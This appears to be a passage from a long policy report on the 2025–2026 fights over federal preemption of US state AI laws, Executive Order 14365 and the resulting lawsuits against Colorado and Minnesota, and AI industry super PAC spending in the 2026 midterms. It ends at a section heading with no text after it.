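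This makes the result moderate evidence that the window was open in 2025. Supporters of safeguards were defending existing law, yet they needed a rebellion inside the governing party to win. But the industry badly wanted the moratorium, and neither its money nor its arguments overcame that rebellion. The proposal's near success also deserves some weight. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an essay from the newsletter Obsolete, observes that the proposal got further than many of its supporters had expected.

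### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single national rule argue first that complying with many state laws is expensive. A company that offers an AI product over the internet has customers in every state, so it has to follow every state's law or withdraw from some markets. Sam Altman told Cruz it was very difficult to imagine OpenAI working out how to comply with 50 different sets of rules. Small firms may suffer more, because a lawyer needs about as many hours to study a new law for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. The American Innovators Network, a start-up group, called the patchwork of state laws a complete barrier to entry for companies with very small budgets. Business groups outside the technology industry, including retailers and manufacturers, made similar complaints.

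A second argument for the moratorium is that large states can in effect set rules for the whole country, though people elsewhere have no vote in California or New York. The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with such problems. Supporters also say that states are legislating too early, a concern similar to Collingridge's. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended the pause as a way of "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation told StateScoop that conflicting state rules would constrain American companies as they competed with China's coordinated national strategy.

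There was little evidence that compliance costs were high, and supporters of the moratorium mostly cited the number of state laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 pending bills. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, found at least 200 laws that it would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), but that count included rules on deepfakes and driverless cars. Few companies have to follow all of these laws. The statements that Cruz's committee gathered from more than ten supporting organisations and experts include no estimate of compliance costs.

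That doesn't show the costs were small. Many of the laws had not yet taken effect, and a start-up that abandons a product because of legal uncertainty has no compliance costs to measure. Even the Center for American Progress conceded that small firms' concerns "may not be baseless". It added that large companies would gain at least as much from the moratorium, since they can afford to comply but want to avoid the scrutiny. For frontier developers, the patchwork of state laws has turned out to be mild because California, New York and Illinois passed such similar laws. Nobody could have been sure of that in June 2025, when New York's bill still included a ban on releasing dangerous models.

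The most damaging objection was that the moratorium put nothing in place of the laws it suspended. Preemption usually comes with a federal rule. The Clean Air Act sets national standards and lets states go further. Supporters of the moratorium preferred to cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, in which Congress barred states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax in its place. That act is a precedent for removing state rules without replacing them, but it covered one narrow kind of tax. The moratorium would have covered hiring, housing, health care and elections, and Cruz's definition of an automated decision system included any statistical model whose score materially influences a human decision, which could include a credit score.

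On the Senate floor, Blackburn said that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on online privacy and on AI imitations of performers, while the states had acted. Supporters of the moratorium answered that a pause would give Congress "breathing room" to write a national law. But the pause would also have removed one of the industry's main reasons to want such a law. Companies will accept a tolerable federal law to be rid of many state rules, but they can wait if they face none. Conflict between jurisdictions has led Congress to act before. In the 1990s, courts disagreed about when online platforms were liable for what their users posted, and Congress responded with Section 230, which still shields the platforms.

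The supporters' arguments justify a federal law with real duties much better than they justify the moratorium. Although Paxton fought the moratorium, she told the Associated Press that she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce. Critics also questioned how sincerely the largest companies wanted a national standard, since the industry had often opposed federal privacy bills that would have overridden many state privacy laws.

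### The attempt through the defence bill

The ban's advocates tried again within five months. On 17 November 2025, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, said his colleagues were considering adding a ban to the National Defense Authorization Act (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passes this bill every year to authorise military spending, and legislators often attach unrelated measures to it because few members want it to fail. The next day, Trump was more forthright than he had been in June, writing on social media that the country must have "one Federal Standard" and telling Congress to put it in the defence bill or pass it separately.

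Trump was now asking for a standard, which seemed to answer the complaint that the first ban replaced state law with nothing. But Scalise's group had published no text, so nobody could tell whether the standard would impose any duties. Negotiators hoped to finish the defence bill that same week.

The votes were also harder to find. A defence bill doesn't go through reconciliation, so it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including seven from Democrats even if every Republican supported it. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called the idea a "poison pill", meaning that it could stop the defence bill from passing. Republicans were not united either. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology said that neither John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, nor Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had done much to promote the plan in public.

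The industry was also divided over tactics. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told The Verge that experienced lobbyists at companies such as Google and Microsoft knew what was achievable, while Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen refused to compromise. Calidas was an opponent, which may have colored his account. But the plan needed the support of seven Democrats, which required concessions, and its backers offered none.

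In December congressional leaders left preemption out of the final defence bill, and Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws on the 11th. This second failure in Congress adds only a little to the evidence from the first, because the same groups fought over much the same proposal. A measure with no published text and no Democratic support would also probably have fallen short of 60 votes even if the industry had been getting stronger.

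The dispute on the right continued into 2026. In January, Bannon told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that AI was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" (Mitchell 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*). By June, the two defeats had convinced some supporters of preemption that they needed to compromise. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, wrote that the 99 to 1 vote had ended the momentum in Congress and that only a bipartisan bargain could override the states. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, with its three-year limit, was an attempt at such a bargain.

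## What have executive orders done to state AI laws?

A year after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, no court had struck down such a law at the administration's request, and there was no sign that any state had lost federal money for having one. Colorado's own legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, the only state law Trump named in the order.

The White House was preparing to act alone before Congress refused it a second time. On 18 November 2025, Trump told Congress to pass a single federal standard. A draft of the order leaked the next day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December.

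### What the order requires

In Executive Order 14365, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump makes three complaints about state laws. Fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. Some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. And some states regulate business beyond their borders. Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national framework instead, and until one exists he wants officials to fight the most "onerous" state laws, a word he doesn't define. He gave them these tasks:

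- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of onerous laws. The list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution.
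- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs the $42.5 billion broadband programme, had until the same date to make states on the list ineligible for some of the money left over. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, must start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws.
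- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had until 11 March to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the policy.

Two of these tasks directly concern frontier developers. Transparency laws like SB 53 could end up on the Commerce list because they require disclosure, and an FCC standard on reporting and disclosure could displace their main provisions.

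The order also exempts some state laws, but only from the draft law for Congress. Trump told the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The order still allows the task force to sue over a child-safety law. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws meant to prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but it could drop that promise at any time.

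### Can a president override state laws?

Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, responded within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation, Broadband Breakfast reported. Butler is right about the law, and supporters of federal action agree with him on this. Jung, who welcomed the administration's later turn to Congress, says only Congress has the authority for broad preemption.

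Trump's lawyers seem to have known this, because the order doesn't declare any state law void. The administration argues that some state AI laws are already unlawful and that the government can ask courts to rule that they are. Trump names two grounds for such suits and a third, catch-all one.

The first ground is interstate commerce. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over trade between states that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden that trade too heavily. This ground looks weak against frontier safety laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. SB 53 treats companies from every state alike, and many of the companies it covers are Californian.

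Trump's second ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws. But very few federal regulations deal with AI models, so there is little for a state law to conflict with. This may help explain the tasks for the FCC and FTC, which could supply the missing federal rules.

The catch-all covers any other reason a law might be unlawful, including that it violates the First Amendment. That argument is probably the most serious threat to transparency laws, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Elon Musk's social media company, X, against parts of a California law that made such companies report how they moderate content. Courts usually give states more room to make companies disclose plain facts about a product. SB 53 falls somewhere in between, because the date of a model's release is a plain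 fact but an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a judgement. The Justice Department is known to have opposed two state laws in court, but neither is a transparency law, so it has yet to try the First Amendment argument where it would matter most to frontier developers.

### What the agencies did

| Instrument | Legal power behind it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The Justice Department's ordinary power to go to court | Created on 9 January; the department joined one suit against a state AI law and filed in support of another |
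| List of onerous laws | Commerce's power to study and advise on communications policy | Unpublished in late June, with no sign of it since |
| Broadband condition | The 2021 infrastructure law, which lets NTIA approve some uses of the money | No notice by late September |
| FCC disclosure standard | Communications statutes that Congress wrote without AI models in mind | Waiting for the Commerce list |
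| FTC policy statement | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November |
| Draft legislation | None until Congress passes it | White House framework published on 20 March |

Courts have had little to rule on except the lawsuits, because the other instruments are unfinished or have no legal force of their own.

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline, Jung found in June. Commerce's delay in publishing its list of state AI laws did the most harm to the plan. The task force was supposed to use the list as a road map, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Without it, the FCC's 90 days do not begin, and NTIA can't tell a state whether its AI laws make it ineligible. Commerce may have delayed because an honest list would include laws from Republican states such as Texas, which would be awkward to publish.

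The broadband threat involves about $21 billion, which was left in the programme after the administration told states to favour the cheapest technologies. States hope to spend it on uses such as mapping, digital skills and emergency call systems. On 6 March NTIA postponed its guidance on the money, including on which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, expected a plan within two months, and in June NTIA's head promised guidance that summer. On 3 September the agency instead offered some of the money for homes and businesses that still lacked service and left other uses to later guidance (Roll Call 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*). The next day it said this later guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance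 Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

By then the delay was hurting every state, including those that didn't regulate AI. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) describes a letter from six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, urging NTIA to release the guidance. A vague threat to withhold money may still make a governor cautious, but legislators who want to avoid the penalty can't tell which bills would incur it.

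If NTIA issues the condition, states will probably sue. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and relate to the programme's purpose. Trump anticipated the second requirement by telling NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens the spread of broadband. The connection is weak, because a rule about a developer's safety plan doesn't make it harder to lay cable.

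The administration has used the same programme against state broadband rules, which are much more closely related to it than AI laws are. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that, in return for a $1.42 billion grant, California had to agree not to enforce its rules on internet prices, reliability and equal treatment of traffic for 14 years against any provider that received the money. California took the grant but disputed the conditions and said it still wanted to enforce some of its rules, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). So the administration is willing to attach such conditions, and even a state that regulates heavily may find the money hard to refuse. The only reason AI laws have not been affected so far may be that Commerce is late.

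The FTC was also late. On 1 July its two commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that singles out Colorado's 2024 act. The argument is that a state law requiring a company to change a model's truthful output makes the company deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. A law like Colorado's would therefore be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with the federal law. EPIC replied in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

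The FTC's theory is partly right, since a company can't obey a state law that actually requires it to lie to consumers. But Colorado's act covered decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. A bank that adjusts its scoring model to avoid disadvantaging a racial group hasn't necessarily said anything false, and it could disclose the adjustment. A policy statement also only announces how an agency reads the law, and judges can disagree. Colorado had already repealed the act by the time the FTC made its proposal, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

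On 20 March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Jung saw the framework as a change of strategy. Lawsuits can attack only one law at a time, so the administration was turning to Congress for what they could not achieve. Congress had not passed such a law by December. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president's order, wants any federal law to distinguish protections "such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". If that view prevailed, transparency laws might survive even Republican preemption, or at least have a federal equivalent.

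### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's act required developers of AI systems, and businesses that use them, to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Unlike SB 53, it did not address catastrophic risk. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the act before that date (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). On 24 April the Justice Department intervened, becoming a party to the case with its own complaint. This was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026).

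In its announcement, the Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on interstate commerce or preemption, the two grounds Trump had named. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, and that it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The second objection was stronger, because the Supreme Court has become very suspicious of racial preferences, even well-meant ones. The first would have had to overcome more than fifty years of employment law restricting practices with unintended unequal effects. Neither would be much use against SB 53, since a duty to publish a safety plan has nothing to do with race or sex.

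On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to delay enforcement. Jung reports that the court blocked enforcement three days later, and counts this as the task force's first legal victory. It was a fairly limited victory, because no judge ever ruled on whether the act was constitutional. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement in which xAI would not ask for an injunction until Weiser had finished writing the act's detailed rules, and Weiser would not enforce the act against xAI until the court had decided on that request.

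On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Did the lawsuits cause the change?

Polis's signature came 35 days after xAI's complaint and 20 days after the Justice Department intervened. Colorado had been backing away from the act almost since it passed, so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits were decisive. Polis had signed the act with public reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025, months before Trump's order, they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

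They were also trying to amend and postpone it again when xAI sued. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* suggests that the suit was partly a response to growing concern that these efforts might not succeed in time. The calendar also explains some of the speed. Colorado's legislature meets for at most 120 days from January, so unless Polis called a special session, any rewrite had to pass by mid-May, whether or not xAI sued.

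The strongest argument that the lawsuits mattered is that they changed what would happen if legislators failed to agree. Legislators had previously managed only to postpone the act. Before April, its defenders could refuse a bad deal, knowing that the act would take effect on 30 June. After Weiser's agreement, refusing would have left them with an act that the state wasn't enforcing against xAI and that the federal government was opposing in court. People in that position tend to accept worse terms. But the pause also made a rewrite less urgent for companies, which might have slowed it down. Comparing drafts of the replacement from before and after 9 April would help show whether its terms got weaker.

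A law weaker than the 2024 act would probably have passed even without the lawsuits, though they may have affected how much weaker it was and perhaps made agreement more likely.

Colorado gives the closing-window argument a clear example of a safeguard that did not last. One of the country's broadest AI laws was removed before its duties took effect, by a governor and legislators who were mostly Democrats, like those who had passed it. Companies had complained about the law from the start, and Governor Polis shared their worries. If the episode shows that the industry is gaining power to block safeguards, that power is over state politicians, and the industry could have used it without Trump's order.

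### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The other known case went better for the state. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of real people into realistic nude ones, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. In August the Justice Department supported xAI with a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government give its view without becoming a party (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

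Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend Minnesota's ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, his main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the ban became law before suing. Frank also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its case, and the company appealed the same day. Minnesota can enforce the law in the meantime, but the ruling gives little indication of how a court would treat the First Amendment argument in a better-prepared case.

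The filing makes the White House's promise to spare laws that protect consumers and children look unreliable. Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that Frank wrote that Minnesota had enacted the ban "democratically and nearly unanimously" to protect the public, and that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The administration adopted an unpopular cause, though a person can hate these images and still think the ban restricts too much lawful speech.

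In both cases the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had filed. Jung notes that the department would find it harder to bring cases on its own, so it needs companies that are willing to sue. A frontier developer that wants to challenge a state law can now hope for help from federal lawyers, which adds to the industry's resources. Other developers may be less keen to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law, so it would be strange for them to challenge it in court. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, and neither of xAI's suits was about catastrophic risk.

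In November 2026 the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### States that kept legislating

Most states seem to have ignored the order. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that by June 2026 legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, including bills from Republicans (ABC News). Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law on outside audits, said of Trump's threat, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Connecticut, where a governor's veto threat had killed an earlier AI bill, enacted new AI rules in 2026, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*.

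The Associated Press found that state legislators had retreated from broad AI laws, such as those that hold developers responsible for bias, toward narrower ones on chatbots, employment and catastrophic risk. It attributed the retreat to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills they considered too onerous for the industry. The retreat began before the executive order, with vetoes like Newsom's in 2024, but the order may have given cautious governors another excuse. Some sponsors may also have quietly dropped ideas because they feared a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money.

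Still, the survival of the frontier safety laws is moderate evidence that the window for safeguards was open in 2026. In the disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, existing policy usually changed when the administration pushed for it. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois were all still law in December 2026, and Illinois had passed the strictest of them while the threat was in force. The evidence would be stronger if the administration had carried out its threats. It was never clear what Illinois stood to lose, because the Commerce Department had not said whether the state's laws were onerous.

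## What did the AI industry's election money achieve?

Within two months of the Senate's vote against the moratorium, some of the AI industry's richest investors and executives set out to change who sits in Congress. Super PACs on their side spent $27.9 million on federal candidates in the 2026 elections. They backed some winners in primaries but lost nearly all the close races they entered in November. Their best-known target, Alex Bores, lost his primary, but to another supporter of AI safety. Super PACs that favour stronger safeguards spent more, $44.4 million, and part of that also came from people who work in AI.

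### From licences to lobbying

Sam Altman called regulation essential at a Senate hearing in May 2023, and proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make developers get the government's approval before releasing a model. By then OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, which did not require a licence.

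Lobbying spending rose over the same years. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as in 2023, according to their filings with Congress.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | about $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | about $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | about $26.3 million |

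These totals cover every federal issue a company lobbied on, which for Meta includes privacy and children's use of social media as well as AI. They also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic has supported several safeguards, and by 2025 it was lobbying on the same scale as OpenAI.

Election spending started later and grew faster. The industry used to account for very little of campaign finance, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

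### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. One of the network's super PACs, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A third, Building the Future, promotes data centres.

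OpenAI has tried to distance itself from Leading the Future. It wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it didn't direct the network. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found it. The connection angered OpenAI's staff, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after they objected. An aide to Ron Conway, the investor who had opposed SB 1047, said Conway regretted giving to the network. The network reported no new donations from July through September 2026.

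Meta concentrated on state governments. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and a separate committee for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections, beginning in Texas and Illinois, where it had a new committee for each party. State legislative campaigns cost far less than congressional ones, so a company that fears state laws has good reason to spend money on them. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that super PACs on both sides of the debate also spent at the state level. The federal totals exclude this state spending, so they understate what the industry spent.

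### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that fought the moratorium. Like Leading the Future, Public First has a super PAC for each party. The two are called "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values."

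In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI regulation and that it didn't want to sit on the sidelines (WYSU, 2026). It has since raised its total to $40 million. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, so none of it should appear in the super PACs' totals. But this condition has limited force, because paying for an organisation's public education work makes it easier for other donors to pay for its campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money, and some Anthropic researchers gave directly to the super PACs.

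Several other groups spent on the same side. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funded You Can Push Back. Guardrails Alliance drew on technology workers and teachers' unions, and veterans of Democratic politics ran Tomorrow Together. The last two are less worried about catastrophic risk than about who controls AI, and they mostly attack candidates instead of supporting them.

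Some people who got rich from AI have paid for campaigns to pass rules that would bind them, and pro-safety super PACs spent about $1.60 on federal candidates for every dollar that pro-industry ones spent. In the election at least, supporters of safeguards did not fall behind as the industry grew. These facts count against the closing-window argument, at least in its simple form, which rests on the assumption that people who get rich from AI will oppose such rules.

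Safeguard supporters' advantage is fragile, however, because it depends heavily on Anthropic and its employees. The company has backed rules that mostly match what it already does. If a stricter safeguard threatened its business, Anthropic might go from being their richest ally to opposing them.

### A method borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies and investors built for the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz helped pay for both, and Josh Vlasto, who had advised Fairshake, became one of Leading the Future's leaders. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and spending freely on allies and possible allies in both parties.

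In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and about $40 million to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Both lost. The next year Congress passed a law that crypto companies had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Investors in AI were understandably impressed, though Porter and Brown both had other problems, and Congress might have passed the law anyway.

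Fairshake's advertisements seldom mentioned crypto because few voters cared about it. Leading the Future did the same with AI. Politicians know who paid for such advertisements and why, even though voters learn nothing about AI policy from them. Before a Republican primary in Texas in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it, only a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

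The method suited crypto better than AI. Hardly anyone based their vote on crypto in 2024, and nobody with comparable money opposed the industry. By 2026 many voters had strong opinions about AI, and Public First was ready to outspend Leading the Future in the race that mattered most to both. In June, Piper (2026) concluded in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that crypto's method doesn't work for AI.

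### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, as its first major target. He was running for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan, which is so heavily Democratic that the party's June primary effectively decides who gets the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, that was more than two-fifths of the two networks' spending on all the primaries. With money from other groups, outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

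Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his earlier job at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the immigration authorities. This was odd, since Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's backers, co-founded Palantir.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly who also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If the campaign against Bores was meant to punish a legislator for writing a safeguard, it succeeded, but it did not elect somebody friendlier to the industry.

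It's also doubtful that Leading the Future's money beat Bores. Piper reports that the attacks brought him attention and support, and Lasher had an advantage unrelated to AI, having once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who backed him. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took its silence as an admission that it had not caused it. Bores thought the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". This is little comfort to supporters of safeguards, because he lost despite about $15 million from Public First. The two campaigns may have largely cancelled each other out, as heavy spending by opposing lobbies often did in the disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues studied.

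### What happened in November

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) provides the most useful totals because it separates the two camps. As of 6 November, super PACs focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million for or against federal candidates, with $27.9 million from one camp and $44.4 million from the other. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, presumably because it includes a slightly different set of committees.

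These figures don't account for everything Leading the Future raised. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans alone gave it $75 million. The network had just over $20 million left in the bank, so even if it spent the entire pro-industry total, more than $25 million must have gone on something else. Staff, consultants and general advertising could explain much of it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

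Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election than in the primaries, spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much the public disliked AI. Another reason may be that national parties spend so much on close races that a million dollars from anyone else makes little difference.

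The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate election than on any other close race. The state had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998. Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to the federal records that Gage used, though press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, mocked the support by calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

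Graham's loss was a defeat for the industry, as *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) presents it, but he might well have lost even without the industry's help. Democrats also won Senate races that night in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where the industry money on the losing side came from crypto. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and they gained more than 40 House seats.

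Party explains the results of the two networks' contested races better than their views on AI do:

| Candidates who won, out of those backed | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Public First | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

Leading the Future's Republicans were Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and its Democrat was Jared Moskowitz in Florida. Public First backed the Republican whom Moskowitz beat, and its only Republican winner was Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska who ran against an independent. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 11 of these 12 candidates, while guessing that the pro-safety candidates would win and the pro-industry ones would lose would have been right for only 7.

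The table leaves out safe seats, including one whose result mattered to both sides. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress from San Francisco with Public First's support. Representative Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, held the seat before him. Wiener's two bills evidently did not keep him from winning, though voters may have liked him for other reasons.

Some of the pro-industry money also went to politicians with little record of serving the industry. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, spent $810,000 on Susan Collins of Maine, who had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. She lost her race. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Such spending may win allies, but it weakens any threat to punish people who support safeguards.

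### How a win rate misleads

A super PAC can report a high win rate by backing candidates who were already likely to win, as Fairshake's record in 2026 shows. A spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, and divided the races by how much doubt there had been about the result. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. It could have lost all 18 and still reported a win rate of 80%.

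Fairshake's record looks worse when measured in dollars, because it spent most heavily where it faced real opposition. About half of its $154.5 million backed candidates who lost. It did better in primaries than in November, when it lost three of its four competitive races, including one in Ohio where the crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

None of this was AI money, though headlines often combined crypto and AI spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the next morning. The Ohio race alone accounts for about 86% of that sum, so the combined figure mostly reflects crypto's losses.

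The same caution applies to the other side's claims of success. All 11 of the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted for defeat in November lost, but that count includes the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, because he was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten politicians were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the swing against the party.

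### Could the money have changed the results?

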